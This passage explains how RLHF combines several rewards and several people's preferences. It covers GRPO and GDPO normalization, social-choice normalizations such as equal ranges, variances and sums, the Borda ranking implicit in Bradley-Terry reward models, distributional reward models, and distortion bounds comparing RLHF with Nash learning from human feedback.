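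Liu and colleagues also say that GDPO can distinguish responses with equal totals, but it doesn't do so in their example when the two rewards have equal weights. Two of the three responses earn only the first reward, and the third earns only the second. The two sets of advantages cancel exactly, so each response gets a total advantage of zero.

In the first experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to use software tools averaged 30.2% accuracy with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO, and it used the correct format in 76% and 81% of cases, respectively. With GRPO but without its division by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3% and the model never learned the format. This was probably because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 while the format reward was 0 or 1, so without the division, groups that differed only in format produced small updates. GRPO's division had enlarged those updates,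 which gave format more weight without anyone choosing to.

The second experiment rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems and, separately, responses of at most 4,000 tokens. With equal weights, a short wrong answer is worth as much as a long right one. In a variant, a response got the length reward only if it was also correct. A 7-billion-parameter model had these results on the AIME mathematics competition:

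| Length reward | Method | Correct (%) | Over the length limit (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | n/a | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| Any short response | GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| Any short response | GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Only if correct | GRPO | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| Only if correct | GDPO | 57.7 | 12.3 |

AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of a few points may not mean much. But under both methods, all three models trained with the plain length reward lost accuracy on AIME as their answers got shorter.

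Changing the weights was a poor way to correct this. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 hardly affected how often the model exceeded the limit, and a clear change came only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model learning the easy reward first, whatever its weight. The conditional reward works better because a short wrong answer can no longer tie with a long right one. It suits cases where one quality should always come first, which is not true of most qualities of a chatbot's answers.

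In the diversity project described earlier, Li and colleagues multiplied their two rewards because adding them could let the one with the larger scale dominate. Multiplication avoids this problem, since doubling either reward doubles every product without changing their order. But it makes the zero point matter. If a Bradley-Terry model gives two responses a quality of −2, the one with a diversity score of 1 gets a product of −2 and the one with a score of 0.5 gets −1, so training would favor the less diverse response. Adding log-sigmoid rewards, as in the section on rewards that level off, depends on a reference point instead.

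### From several rewards to several people

Economists have long studied the same sum with people in place of rewards. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if each person's preferences over gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, society's preferences do too, and society is indifferent whenever everyone is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W = w1·u1 + w2·u2 + ...

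The theorem does not determine the weights. Each person's utility has an arbitrary unit, so doubling all of one person's utilities and halving their weight gives the same ranking. Choosing weights therefore means deciding how many units of one person's utility count as much as one unit of another's.

One method, relative utilitarianism, scales each person's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1, then adds them across people. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derive it from a set of axioms in *Relative Utilitarianism*. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) prefer to give everyone's utilities the same variance. They also apply this method to moral theories, for someone unsure which is right.

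Suppose Carla assigns utilities of 1, 0 and 0 to responses a, b and c, and Dan assigns 0, 1 and 0.5. Both sets already run from 0 to 1, so the 0-to-1 rule leaves them unchanged. The standard deviation is 0.47 for Carla and 0.41 for Dan, so variance normalization multiplies her utilities by 2.12 and his by 2.45. The table includes a third method, which Amartya Sen mentioned in 1970 to show that the 0-to-1 rule isn't the only symmetrical one. It sets each person's worst option to 0 and makes their utilities sum to 1.

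| Normalization | Total for a | Total for b | Total for c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal ranges | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Equal variances | 2.12 | 2.45 | 1.22 |
| Equal sums | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The first rule gives a tie, the second a win for b, and the third a win for a. All three treat Carla and Dan alike, and the utilities don't determine which rule is right.

### What counts as an equal say

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that equal variances come closest to giving everyone an "equal say". Equal ranges might not do this. If one person rates five of ten options 1 and the rest 0, and another rates a single option 1 and the rest 0, their ranges are equal. But the first person prefers one option to the other in 56% of the possible pairs, and the second in only 20%. Variance normalization compensates by making the second person's differences larger, so that everyone has the same average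 squared difference between two randomly chosen options.

Under both rules, the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a fourth response, d, which Carla rates 0 and Dan rates −1. Normalization now shrinks the differences between Dan's other ratings, and a beats b under either rule, even though nobody would choose d and no one's view of a or b has changed. This violates Kenneth Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Dhillon and Mertens accept the violation because they see no way to judge how strongly someone prefers a to b except by looking at how that person ranks a and b against other options. They drop the part of Arrow's condition that stops the strength of preferences from affecting the result.

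The choice of which responses to normalize over also matters for RLHF. GRPO, MO-GRPO and GDPO normalize over the few responses in one group, while a fixed standard deviation for each reward covers all prompts. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these approaches narrow and broad, and favor the broad one, partly because every narrow method of this kind can produce cycles. With only two options, narrow normalization makes the difference between them the same size for everyone, so the majority wins. If three people rank three responses as abc, bca and cab, and the responses are compared two at a time, then a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Three rewards with these rankings would produce the same cycle under MO-GRPO in groups of two.

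### Some people do care more

An equal scale ignores that some people have more at stake than others. Carla might prefer a on a whim while Dan needs b to choose a medicine, and normalization would still give them about the same influence. A defender can reply that utilities from gambles don't show how much is at stake for each person, so equal treatment is at least impartial. That is a reasonable default when nobody knows who cares more, but often we do know something. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues themselves say that we very often seem able to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

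Whitfill and Slocum propose normalizing variance across people by dividing each labeler's payments by that labeler's standard deviation. HelpSteer2's scaled loss weights votes by grade but doesn't put annotators on a common scale.

All of these scales also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. Carla loses under equal variances, but if she claims to value c halfway between a and b, her standard deviation falls to match Dan's and the three responses tie. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, says that any such method can be manipulated by lying unless it sometimes overrides preferences that everyone shares or makes one person a dictator. Its author considers the group's search for a normalization a failure in a sense, because none stood out as clearly the best.

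### One reward model for people who disagree

Developers who fit a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's comparisons combine people's preferences without choosing weights or a normalization. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that the resulting rewards implicitly rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. This result assumes unlimited data, random pairs of responses, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

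The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, the number of wins that the model predicts for each response equals its actual number of wins. The predicted number rises with the response's reward, and every response faces the same rivals, so the one that wins more often must have the higher reward. (The paper also includes a small penalty on large rewards, which doesn't change the order.)

Borda count is a kind of normalization. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals its percentile in each person's ranking, averaged over people. If Carla and Dan choose without errors and flip a coin when indifferent, b wins 62.5% of its comparisons, a wins 50% and c wins 37.5%, so the reward model ranks b first and would do so even if Carla cared a thousand times more than Dan.

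Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from an answer that includes the information and 20% gain 10. Including it raises average utility by 1.2, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives that answer a reward 1.4 higher.

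The reward model ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably regular distribution for every response. These conditions are plausible when people's tastes vary, but not when a response contains information that a few people badly need. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons. They also warn that simply favoring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

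They propose having the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response, so that a wide distribution can reveal disagreement. They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to break a chatbot's safeguards. A distributional model that ranked responses by the bottom 1% of their predicted scores ranked the harmful response higher on 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, versus 68.2% for the ordinary model.

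Using the bottom 1% assumes that a response's harshest judges matter most. This makes sense for bomb-making instructions but little sense for jokes. The researchers tested only the reward models, without training a policy on them.

### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad the result can be for the average user. They define distortion as the average utility of the best possible policy divided by the average utility of the policy that a method finds, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users could get as little as half of what was achievable. Their main assumptions are:

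- Every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response to a single prompt.
- A user prefers x to y with probability σ(k·(u(x) − u(y))), where k is the same for everyone. (The paper writes β for k, which here already stands for the KL penalty.)
- The number of comparisons is unlimited, but each user may make only one.
- The two responses in a pair are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which gives every response some chance of appearing.

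The bounds depend on the quantity

D = (k/2) · (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

With one comparison per user and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below D. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves exactly D. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other policy within the same KL limit, and it does this without fitting a reward.

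RLHF does worse. Without a KL limit, it picks the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most D². For large k, that distortion is at least about k, or roughly 2D. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with k, and it has no upper bound if the two responses in a pair aren't independent draws.

The table gives D and D² for different values of k, expressed as the chance that a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0:

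| Chance of picking the better response | k | Best guarantee, D | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit, D² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.5 | 12 |

The guarantee gets worse as users become more reliable, because their errors are the only evidence of how strongly they prefer one option to another. Without errors, the comparisons show only the order of their preferences.

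The formula for D comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which is steep near zero and then flattens. A small difference in utility therefore shifts more votes per unit of utility than a large one, by a factor of up to D. Suppose k = 4.6, and 2.3% of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.7% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Each response then wins half of its comparisons against any other, so a developer can't tell from the comparisons that a is better on average. But a's average utility is 0.023, which is 2.3 times the others' average of 0.0098.

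RLHF can do badly under a KL limit because the data don't match the policy. Suppose raters mostly compared a and b with a third response, c, which the starting policy almost never gives. The rewards for a and b then mainly reflect how often each beat c. A tiny minority who love b can push its reward above a's, even though a is better on average, and the KL limit mostly restricts the policy to a and b. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether the loss can be as large when the compared responses come from the starting policy itself, as they often do in practice.

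Two of the assumptions determine in advance how people are compared. The first is that k is the same for everyone, which makes the size of people's errors the common unit, so a careful rater again looks like one with strong preferences. The second is that distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero is. If every utility in the example were halved and then raised by 0.5, all utilities would still fit between 0 and 1 and all choices between gambles would stay the same, but the policies would differ by about 1% instead of a factor of 2.3.

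A developer who knows something about a chatbot's users can avoid some of these trade-offs by giving different users different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends NLHF to overlapping groups of users. Its policy can depend on which groups a user belongs to, and with enough data it guarantees a distortion of at most D in every group, measured against the best single policy for that group. If nearly all the members of a group share a favorite response and the KL limit allows that response, the group's distortion approaches 1. In the Pell Grant example, a chatbot that knew students' family incomes could give the information to those who need it.

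Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. They calculated these figures by averaging the ratings, which treats one person's point as worth the same as another's.
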